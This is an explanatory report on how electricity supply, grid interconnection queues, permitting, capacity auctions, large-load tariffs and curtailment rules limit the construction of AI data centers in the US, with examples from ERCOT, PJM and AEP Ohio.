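# Electricity, Permitting and Local Opposition as Limits on AI Data Centers

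## What an AI data center needs, and who must approve it

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of chips for developing and running AI models. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These sites differ from ordinary data centers mainly in how much electricity they use in a small space. One cabinet of recent Nvidia chips, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in a conventional data center. The largest campuses now need more power than the city of San Diego uses on average.

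A project on this scale needs land, electricity, cooling, chips and tens of billions of dollars. It also needs permission, and several bodies can delay or reject it. Their decisions may slow AI development or mostly change where companies build, depending on how each limit works and how much computing a given amount of electricity supports.

### From land purchase to running chips

Developers choose a site mainly for its power supply. Closeness to users matters little, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Companies can therefore build wherever they find gas, transmission lines and accommodating officials, which in the United States has meant Texas, the Midwest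 and the South. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that Oracle operates for OpenAI, requires 875 acres, about 1 GW of electricity, $32 billion and around two years of construction. Some 3,000 workers were on site in July 2025.

A developer who owns the land still needs approval to build a data center on it. Ungovr's *United States* guide notes that federal law has no license specifically for data centers, and state and local law governs where they can be built. According to a 2026 guide from the Utah Legislature, the city or county is the one authority that is nearly always involved. If the project fits the existing zoning, officials check it against the rules in an administrative review. If the land must be rezoned, the local government makes a policy decision and can refuse. The law firm DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026) reports that large campuses typically need rezoning, a special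 exception or some other discretionary approval, so the biggest projects tend to need the approvals that are easiest to refuse.

Approval can be slow. In Maryland, rezoning takes 12 to 24 months, the preliminary plan 12 to 18, the site plan 6 to 9 and the building permit 1 or 2, according to the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). Done one after another, the four steps would take about two and a half to four and a half years. Some steps overlap, and other states move faster, but approval can take longer than construction.

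Meanwhile, the developer needs electricity, which data centers have generally bought from the local utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). The utility, often together with the regional grid operator, studies whether existing lines and power plants can handle the new load, and the developer may have to wait years for power. A state utility commission approves the rates and, in many states, any new lines or plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission.

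A developer can avoid some of this by generating its own power. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) runs its Memphis campus, Colossus 2, mainly on about 1.3 GW of its own gas turbines and batteries, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. But depending on the type of plant, the developer may then need a permit from FERC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Army Corps of Engineers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. A new gas pipeline may also need FERC's approval.

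Even a site that takes all its power from the grid normally needs an air permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute. Local air districts handle these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, according to Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants*. Facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements. Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that threshold within hours, which helps explain why companies reserve diesel for emergencies.

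A large campus that uses evaporative cooling can consume millions of gallons of water a day, according to Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*. In most western states, the developer must acquire water rights separately from the land. Elsewhere, the municipal utility must confirm that it can supply the site, and Maryland also requires a state water permit.

A project needs all of these approvals. ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* describes how a developer may control the land, have preliminary permits in progress and have customers waiting, and then find that the power timeline, the water plan or local politics no longer supports the deal.

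The chips are installed last and account for most of the cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, during which crews fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. A developer that loses its site before this work begins loses much less than the full $38 billion per gigawatt, and can still send the chips elsewhere.

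### What the chips do

AI companies use this equipment for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Experiments include the smaller runs, failed ideas and unreleased models that come before a final training run. Inference uses the trained model to answer users, and a single chatbot response takes roughly 100 trillion calculations.

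The final training run gets most of the public attention, but *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows that it took less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three companies: OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. One data center can also host all three kinds of work at once. A company that loses a planned site can therefore choose what to cut, and it need not cut the next large training run first.

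### From megawatts to computation

Power figures for the same site can differ widely because they measure different things. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.3 needs 1.3 GW of supply for every gigawatt the computing equipment draws.

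The ratio rises on hot days, when cooling needs the most power, and a grid connection has to cover the peak. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at the big cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. The company reported about 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2, a figure that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets as the power of the GPU servers alone. Adding the other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 would bring facility power to about 335 MW.

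IT power sets the number of chips a site can run, and the number of chips sets how much computation it can do:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × time

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice.

Take a site with 1 GW of IT power, filled with Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip that serves as the field's yardstick. Each one needs about 1.4 kW once it carries its share of the server and network. A real site in Atlanta comes out almost the same: Globaia, using Epoch AI's data, lists 12,448 chips, mostly H100s, on 17.3 MW, or 1.39 kW each. One gigawatt therefore runs about 700,000 chips. At 10^15 operations per second, 40% utilization and 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is

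700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP,

or about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 3, xAI's leading model of early 2025.

Every term in the formula counts equally, so halving the power or the time halves the compute. The chip's speed depends partly on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and almost twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use.

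The choice of chip matters more. To compare sites, Epoch AI converts each site's hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak 8-bit speed. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites at the end of November 2026, along with a much smaller Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column divides power by compute.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | kW per H100-equivalent |
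|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818 | 1.27 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019 | 0.81 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Nvidia | 676 | 770 | 0.88 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Nvidia | 636 | 769 | 0.83 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81 | 2.10 |

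A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. Because computing per megawatt varies, the largest site by power need not be the largest by compute. An earlier version of Epoch AI's ranking shows that in late November New Carlisle led on power and Colossus 2 led on compute. Colossus 2 has since expanded and now leads on both, while New Carlisle is second by power and third by compute. All of these figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

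### How much exists, and how fast it grows

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW of facility power, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the rated power of every chip sold by 2.5, to allow for servers, networking, cooling and losses. The figure assumes that every chip runs at full power, but average consumption at large sites is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

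Most of this computing probably lies outside the companies that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20.2 million worldwide through 2025 (Cottier, 2026, *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*), which would give OpenAI about 8%. National or global totals are therefore a poor guide to how much computing frontier developers have.

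The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year and compute by about 3.3. The ratio of compute to power has risen by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches the roughly 40% annual gain in AI hardware's energy efficiency that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports. So even if the largest site stopped gaining power, newer chips would keep increasing its compute, though much more slowly.

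The compute trend is based on only ten record-setting observations, and when Cottier varied the data within their margins of error, the fitted growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. In June 2026, he expected no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest project under way, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

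Construction is quick for projects of this size. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, partly based on forecasts. Some of those forecasts proved optimistic. xAI had projected 12 months for Colossus 2, but later estimates imply that the site passed 1 GW between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after crews began clearing land in late February 2025. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 1 GW in July 2026, but the capacity increases in its *AI data centers updates* (2026) suggest a date of about the start of November. These delays are short, but construction times are counted from when crews start clearing the land, so they exclude any years a developer spent beforehand on zoning or waiting for a grid study.

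### Which limit sets the pace

A constraint is binding if relaxing it alone would let companies build more. Suppose a developer has 1 GW of power but only enough chips to use 700 MW. Chips are the binding constraint, and another power plant would add no computing. The binding constraint can differ between places and change over time. A zoning refusal can stop a project in one county without reducing the total built nationally if the developer has a second site ready.

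Chips, capital or labor could be the main limit instead of electricity. In China, chips appear to be the main limit. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the country's chip shortage to worsen, and judges that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that the main limit on Huawei's output now is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, though by 2028 the constraint starts to shift toward the performance of each chip. Capital is a more plausible limit in the United States. Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz calculated in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on outside money. Her colleague Campbell Hutcheson nevertheless concluded in August,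 from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The case for labor is the weakest. Abilene needed thousands of workers at once, and many such projects are competing for the same trades, but developers have still been finishing gigawatt sites in about two years.

Epoch AI's writers differ in how much they emphasize electricity as a limit. Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connection points has held companies back and pushed them toward on-site gas generation. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, in an essay listed in Epoch AI's survey of energy use. The cost of power helps reconcile these views. At the 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ostrovsky gives as the long-run US price, a site drawing 1 GW around the clock would spend $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year on electricity,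 against about $30 billion to build and equip it. A company that has committed that much can afford to pay well above the usual price for power, but it has much less control over how long a utility takes to connect it.

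## How a data center gets a grid connection

Connecting a large data center to the grid takes several steps: the developer's request, a load study, a list of upgrades, a division of costs, an agreement, construction and energization, when the utility turns the power on. The rules differ by region. Texas is a useful example because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's electricity, rewrote its rules in 2026.

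### From request to power

A developer first tells the local utility the site's location, its peak power demand, and when it will need the power. ERCOT treats a single site with a peak demand above 75 MW as a large load, which needs its own study. Filing a request costs little, which causes problems at every later step.

For the load study, engineers add the data center to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They then list the upgrades needed to prevent the overloads and estimate the cost of each. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), engineers first assess the wider network in a system impact study, then work out the physical connection in a second study. The developer sees a cost estimate after each study and decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and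 2023 came after the system impact study.

Much of the delay comes from repeating studies. Engineers assume that the projects ahead in the queue will be built and will pay for their upgrades. If one withdraws, the studies of the projects behind it may no longer be valid. According to ERCOT (2026), a large new request in Texas could also invalidate the studies of projects further along, because engineers studied requests one at a time. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reports that the Texas system, meant for 40 to 50 projects, received 225 requests in 2025.

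In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a different method. ERCOT now studies eligible projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Projects with suitable earlier studies keep the capacity set in those studies. Others may get all or part of the power requested, or none until a later batch. Developers had to submit their documents by July 10, 2026. Under the schedule in ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026), utilities then had 60 days to propose upgrades to a model of the 2032 grid, and results were due by April 9, 2027. Developers would have until June to post financial security and prove control of their sites, and ERCOT would publish the final transmission plan in the fall. Even if ERCOT kept to this schedule, developers would wait about 15 months from application to final plan, and construction of the upgrades would begin only after that.

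The parties also have to settle who pays. A data center normally pays for its own substation and the line that feeds it, but other customers may share the cost of strengthening the wider network. If the data center never opens, the utility can be left with equipment that nobody needs. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh says utilities are therefore asking developers for more money (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Once the developer signs an agreement, the utility can start on the upgrades.

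Large transformers are among the slowest equipment to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in mid-2025. A new substation cannot operate without them, so a utility that has no spare and did not order early may still be waiting for one when the data center is finished.

New transmission lines can take much longer, largely because of permits. The builder typically needs approval from the utility commission in each state along the route, rights of way from the landowners and, on federal land, an environmental review. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for a federal right of way in 2008 and started construction in 2023. A data center next to a strong existing line may avoid most of this, which makes such sites valuable.

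Before a site can draw grid power, ERCOT also checks how it would behave during a grid disturbance. Data centers protect their equipment by switching to backup power when the grid voltage dips. If several large ones do so at once, generation suddenly exceeds demand, and the grid's frequency can become unstable. In June 2026, ERCOT identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3.2 GW of demand in this way, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

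### The separate queue for power plants

Power plants wait in their own interconnection queue and go through similar studies. A shortage of new plants can delay a data center even after its own studies are complete, because the grid needs enough generation to serve it. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect new customers they cannot serve reliably. A data center may have to wait years for full service, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

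The median wait for power plants has more than doubled since the mid-2000s. Works in Progress puts it at under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), which measures the time from the request to commercial operation, gives 22 months for plants built in 2008, 36 months for 2015 and 55 months for 2024. For plants that started in 2025, the median was about five years. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a slight improvement, with a median of 4.8 years for plants that started in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

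These totals include construction, but much of the time passes before the developer has an agreement. In 2025, the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement.

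PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, from New Jersey to the Chicago area. Its report, *PJM's Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics (2026)*, covers 306 generator projects that entered a three-round series of system impact studies. The rounds took 120, 183 and 152 days on average, about 15 months in total, and only 130 projects reached the third.

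PJM's generator queue shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). This was largely because PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 to work through the backlog, and developers dropped 158 GW of solar and 101 GW of batteries. When PJM opened its new process, 715 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity qualified for study.

### Why request totals overstate demand

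Requests from large loads have grown even faster. In Texas, they rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 they had reached about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it from data centers. The Texas grid's record peak demand is 85.5 GW.

Data Center Frontier gives a breakdown from ERCOT's April 2026 report, when applications through 2033 came to 445.8 GW:

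| Stage | Large loads (GW) |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 |
| Approved to energize, but not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Energized | 5.9 |

Some of these projects are not due to open for years, so the small energized share alone does not prove that the rest are speculative. But 72% of the capacity had no studies. ABC13 Houston reports that forecasts based on such requests imply Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, and that ERCOT itself says the forecasts are wrong.

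Developers have good reasons to request power for more data centers than they will build. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that a company can apply at several sites at little cost and build at only one. Queue position can also decide who gets power first, so a company that waits until its project is fully funded may end up behind a speculative request. A former senior director at Google, quoted by RTO Insider, said there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers being built. When Exelon, which owns utilities in several large eastern cities, tightened its collateral requirements, its pipeline of data center projects it considered highly probable shrank by 40%.

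Once a year, PJM's utilities send it forecasts of the large loads they expect, and PJM decides how much to include in its own forecast. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, November 2025) charts the latest requests on an axis that runs to 140 GW but does not give a total. PJM concluded that the evidence supported at most about 30 GW of data center growth between 2025 and 2030. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel had objected in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that the requests far exceeded national forecasts and that utilities used very different standards for which projects to include.

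To reduce the requests, PJM separated projects with firm commitments, such as a signed service or construction agreement, from the rest. In many areas, it counted none of the uncommitted projects' capacity before 2030 and only half of it afterward. It also generally assumed that a data center would use 70% of the power it requested and take at least three years to reach full demand. Only projects with firm commitments affect how much generating capacity PJM buys.

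Inflated requests can slow real projects. They take up engineers' time and leave planners unsure which lines and power plants to build. A utility may trust too many requests and charge its customers for equipment nobody uses, or discount them too heavily and leave a real data center without power.

### Spare energy and scarce capacity

A grid can have spare electricity for most of the year and still be unable to accept another data center. Operators must meet demand in every hour, including the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter mornings, and they need reserves in case plants fail. Outside those peaks, much of the equipment sits idle. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused half the time in 2024, according to Works in Progress. A data center that runs around the clock can use that spare capacity, but it also adds to demand at the peak.

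PJM uses auctions to secure enough capacity. It pays power plants to be available in a future year, and it pays some customers to reduce their demand when needed. It credits each plant only with the output it can rely on when the system is under the most strain. The target is enough capacity to limit shortages to one event in ten years. Prices have risen more than elevenfold since the auction for 2024/25:

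| Delivery year | Price for most of PJM ($ per MW per day) | Shortfall against the reliability requirement (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | None |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | None |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 209 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 6,517 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 6,831 |

A price cap applied to the last three auctions. Without it, the price for 2028/29 would have been $554.72, and as much as $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The cap protects customers, but PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) says it can also reduce investment in new supply. Removing the cap would not have closed the gap in July 2026, because there was too little supply on offer. Power plants and other suppliers offered 139,595 MW, of which PJM bought 138,318 MW (PJM, 2026). Buying the rest would still have left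 PJM more than 5,500 MW short.

The auction brought in only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants, while PJM's peak demand forecast rose by about 2,000 MW. The shortfall leaves PJM with a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of the target of about 20%. This makes running the system riskier, but it does not mean that PJM expects blackouts in 2028. PJM has scheduled its next auction for December 2026.

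Data centers are a main cause of the tight market, but slow connections for power plants have made it worse. Works in Progress reports that the cost of PJM's annual auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion while many gigawatts of renewable projects had waited in the queue for at least five years. It estimates that connecting 30% of those projects would have cut the cost by 63%.

Capacity for 1 GW costs about $119 million a year at $325 per megawatt per day. It would cost about $202 million at the uncapped price, which is still small next to the site's electricity bill. But paying more cannot bring a power plant online by 2028 if the plant has no grid connection or no equipment.

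### Buildings and chips waiting for power

Some data centers have stood empty for lack of power. Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build one in Santa Clara, California. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that the building was still an empty shell because the city's utility could not yet supply it, and that a nearby 48 MW building owned by Stack Infrastructure was empty for the same reason. That month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. He blamed a shortage of finished buildings with power, so slow construction may have been part of the problem.

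In a larger case, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in new data center connections in August 2026 while ERCOT audited the proposals. According to Utility Dive, the pause stopped 17 large loads, mostly data centers, that had passed every check except the final approval to energize. Together they would eventually draw 6.6 GW, but they would build up to that over about five years, so much less than 6.6 GW of computing was waiting. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of planned load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aims to finish the audit by December 10, and one of its officials said that the Batch Zero study would miss its April deadline.

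Burke expects 50 to 60% of US data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that companies hope for. This is one insurance broker's prediction, and a late project can still open. AI executives have also described electricity as their main limit. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. These executives would benefit from faster connections, but their statements are consistent with what companies are spending to bypass the grid.

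Other evidence suggests that the grid has not stopped overall growth. The largest AI sites have kept doubling in power about every ten months. In PJM, data centers drew about 8.2 GW at the July 2025 peak, above the forecast of about 7.7 GW (PJM, 2026). In Texas, the 3.2 GW that was approved but not operating in April 2026 already had permission to connect, so either something else was holding those projects back or they were still installing equipment.

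Growth might have been even faster with quicker connections. There is stronger evidence that the grid slows development at particular sites, especially where local lines are full, than that it limits the total amount of AI computing. Some companies have also started operating without a full connection. When xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines and began running its chips while it waited for the utility's upgrades.

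## Tariffs, curtailment rules and connection reform

Regulators and utilities can change how long a data center waits for power and the terms on which it connects. Large-load tariffs set the rates and contract terms for very large customers. Curtailment rules let a grid operator cut a customer's supply when power is short, and connection reforms change how engineers study connection requests. Any of these can speed up or delay data centers, depending on the details.

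### What AEP Ohio asks of a data center

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped connecting new data centers in 2023 because its grid was constrained and its projected demand was rising rapidly. The moratorium ended after state regulators told the utility to write a tariff specifically for data centers, in an order announced in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites and expansions of 25 MW or more.

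A developer must first show that it owns, leases or has an option on the land, and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a load study. If it goes ahead, it signs a contract for a fixed amount of capacity. It can take up to four years to reach that amount, and the contract then runs for another eight.

The tariff protects other customers mainly through a minimum payment. Utilities bill large customers partly on demand, the highest rate at which they draw power during the month. Any customer above about 117 MW pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it draws less. The earlier minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys.

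For a 1 GW customer, the minimum is therefore 850 MW once the site finishes ramping up. The cost depends on the rate, which can change during the contract. The table assumes $10 per kilowatt per month throughout, a four-year ramp at the lowest levels the tariff allows, and minimum payments of 85% during the ramp.

| Obligation | Rule | Amount for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum charges per year after the ramp | 85% of contracted capacity | $102 million |
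| Minimum charges over 12 years | Ramp plus eight years | $1.11 billion |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges | $553 million |
| Cash needed to avoid posting collateral | More than ten times the collateral | Over $5.5 billion |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges | $306 million |

The exit fee does little to reduce a customer's commitment. A customer with a four-year ramp can't leave by paying it until the end of year nine, when three years of the contract remain. Leaving then costs as much as the minimum charges for those three years.

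The charges are small next to the roughly $30 billion cost of the site, and a busy data center would pay most of them anyway. Because the bill is based on the monthly peak, a site that averages 70% of its capacity but sometimes runs near full power pays nothing extra. A company that filled only part of its site and never drew more than 600 MW would pay for 250 MW it did not use, or about $30 million a year at the assumed rate.

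Collateral requirements could be harder on smaller developers. To avoid posting collateral, a customer needs both strong credit ratings and enough cash, though a financial sponsor that co-signs the contract can help it qualify. A new company without such a sponsor would have to provide a guarantee or collateral worth more than half a billion dollars before receiving any power. It would also have to reimburse the utility's construction costs if it canceled the project or delayed it by more than 12 months. If the utility is late, the customer can ask regulators to adjust the length of the contract.

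### What happened to the queue in Ohio

Before the tariff, about 50 customers wanted 30 GW from AEP Ohio, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* (2026) reports that developers then paid for studies covering 13.0 GW at 36 sites and had signed contracts for 5.6 GW by February 2026.

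The largest drop, about 17 GW, came when developers had to prove control of their land and pay for a study. The fee for a 1 GW site is $100,000. Few companies prepared to spend $30 billion would give up over that fee, so much of this demand was probably speculative or duplicated elsewhere. The 7.4 GW that disappeared between the studies and the contracts is harder to interpret, because some developers may have had real projects but disliked the terms, the upgrade costs or the date they could get power.

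Ohio manufacturers, however, argue that AEP Ohio's original figures were inflated (Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). If so, the fall in those figures is little evidence of how well the tariff works, though it still gives planners a better forecast. When AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, sent its demand projections to PJM, it counted only the new Ohio projects that had paid for a study.

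The free-market Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff could drive data centers to other states. The queue figures can't rule this out, because they don't show where developers went after withdrawing. But AEP Ohio now has about 17.9 GW under contract, including 12.2 GW signed before the tariff took effect, compared with peak demand of 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. The tariff has not left the utility short of data centers to connect, and it replaced a moratorium on connecting new projects.

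### Texas and emergency curtailment

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, combines similar screening with a curtailment rule. It covers customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that they control their sites and disclose any similar request in Texas that might lead them to drop the one they are filing.

Large customers that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply during a "firm load shed", when ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers as a last resort to keep the grid from collapsing. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also direct large customers to reduce demand or switch to backup generators. A separate program pays customers that volunteer to cut demand.

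The mandatory cuts should reduce computing only slightly, because such emergencies are rare. During the February 2021 winter storm, Texas utilities shed load for about 70 hours. A data center that shut down completely for that long would lose 0.8% of a year's operation. However, the law makes emergency curtailment a condition of connecting and does not entitle data centers to faster service in return.

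Texas's screening rules affect far more projects than its emergency rule. Regulators now send large requests through ERCOT's batch studies. The law firm Linklaters (2026) reports that ERCOT expects to accept applications for the next batch in summer 2027, so a developer that missed the first deadline could lose a year before its study begins. Data centers could also lose more time to Governor Greg Abbott's pause on new connections than to the emergency rule. A data center that was ready in August 2026 and had to wait until the audit's December target would lose about four months, roughly 40 times as long as the 2021 outages.

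Senate Bill 6 also covers co-location, in which a data center sits beside a power plant and takes electricity directly from it. If the plant already supplies the grid, state regulators must review the arrangement and can impose conditions. Without this review, a data center could take power that other customers depend on without adding new supply.

### How much demand the grid could absorb

A data center can also agree to curtailment in exchange for an earlier connection, giving up some power when the grid is most strained. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand, about 10% of US peak demand, if the new customers could give up 0.25% of their maximum annual energy use.

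The researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of peak demand. For each area, they used the highest summer and winter peaks in those years as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted whatever exceeded the seasonal limit. If an area's limit was 100 GW and existing demand was 96 GW, for example, a new 6 GW load would have to shed 2 GW in that hour. The curtailment rate is

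energy cut from the new load in a year ÷ (new load × hours in the year).

They averaged this rate over the nine years and adjusted the size of the new load until it reached the chosen limit.

Cutting the new load's annual energy use by 0.25% is equivalent to shutting it down completely for about 22 hours a year. Most of the cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours, and the new load would lose about a quarter of its power in an average affected hour. The average cut would last 1.7 hours, which implies about 50 cuts a year.

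The study's main weakness is that it leaves out transmission. A region may have enough power plants while the lines to a particular site are full, and the researchers caution that the total "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of what the grid can add. They also left out limits on how quickly power plants can start and change their output. But the estimate is cautious in one respect, because it does not count the reserves that grids normally keep above their historical peaks.

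New data centers with uninterrupted service have probably used some of this spare capacity since 2024, and PJM already expects to fall short of its reserve target. Even on the original figures, PJM could add 13.3 GW at the 0.25% curtailment limit and 23.6 GW at 1%, less than the roughly 30 GW of data center growth it considers plausible by 2030. Flexible data centers could speed up part of this growth, but the region would still need more power plants.

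Customers that connect later would also lose a larger share of their energy if they had to take all of the extra cuts. Raising the national total from 98 GW to 126 GW doubles average curtailment from 0.5% to 1%. If only the last 28 GW took the extra cuts, those customers would lose about 2.75% of their energy.

Data centers might not accept such cuts. Their operators have rarely joined programs that pay customers to reduce demand, because their contracts require constant service and the payments have been small. Cuts may be easier for AI, since a company can pause training or move some work to another site. Google has already reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several places, including Oregon and Taiwan. But Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that training accounts for only 30% of the energy a model uses in a year, while answering users takes 60%. Pausing training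 could cover an average cut of a quarter of the new load, but not the cuts of more than half that are needed in roughly one in eight affected hours.

In those hours, a data center could run on batteries or its own generators without losing any computing. Many already have the equipment. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM's territory switched to on-site power after a routine disturbance, according to PJM (2026). The event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history, and it disturbed the whole eastern US grid because PJM had not expected it. A useful curtailment program needs data centers to be able to switch in the same way, but under the grid operator's control. Air permits may also limit how long diesel generators can run.

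### Curtailment against a two-year wait

A data center that could open now with interruptible power or in two years with uninterrupted power would usually lose far less computing to curtailment than to the two-year wait. The table uses the Duke results and assumes that computing falls in proportion to power and that on-site generation replaces none of the curtailed power.

| Energy curtailed | New load nationwide (GW) | Hours affected per year | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | Years of curtailment to match a two-year wait |
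|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 22 | 800 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 44 | 400 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 88 | 200 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 438 | 40 |

A power cut can waste more computing time than the cut itself lasts, since a training run has to save its progress and restart. If each of the 50 or so annual cuts at the 0.25% limit wasted an extra hour of the whole site's computing, the annual loss would rise from 22 hours to about 72. The losses would still take more than 240 years to add up to the wait.

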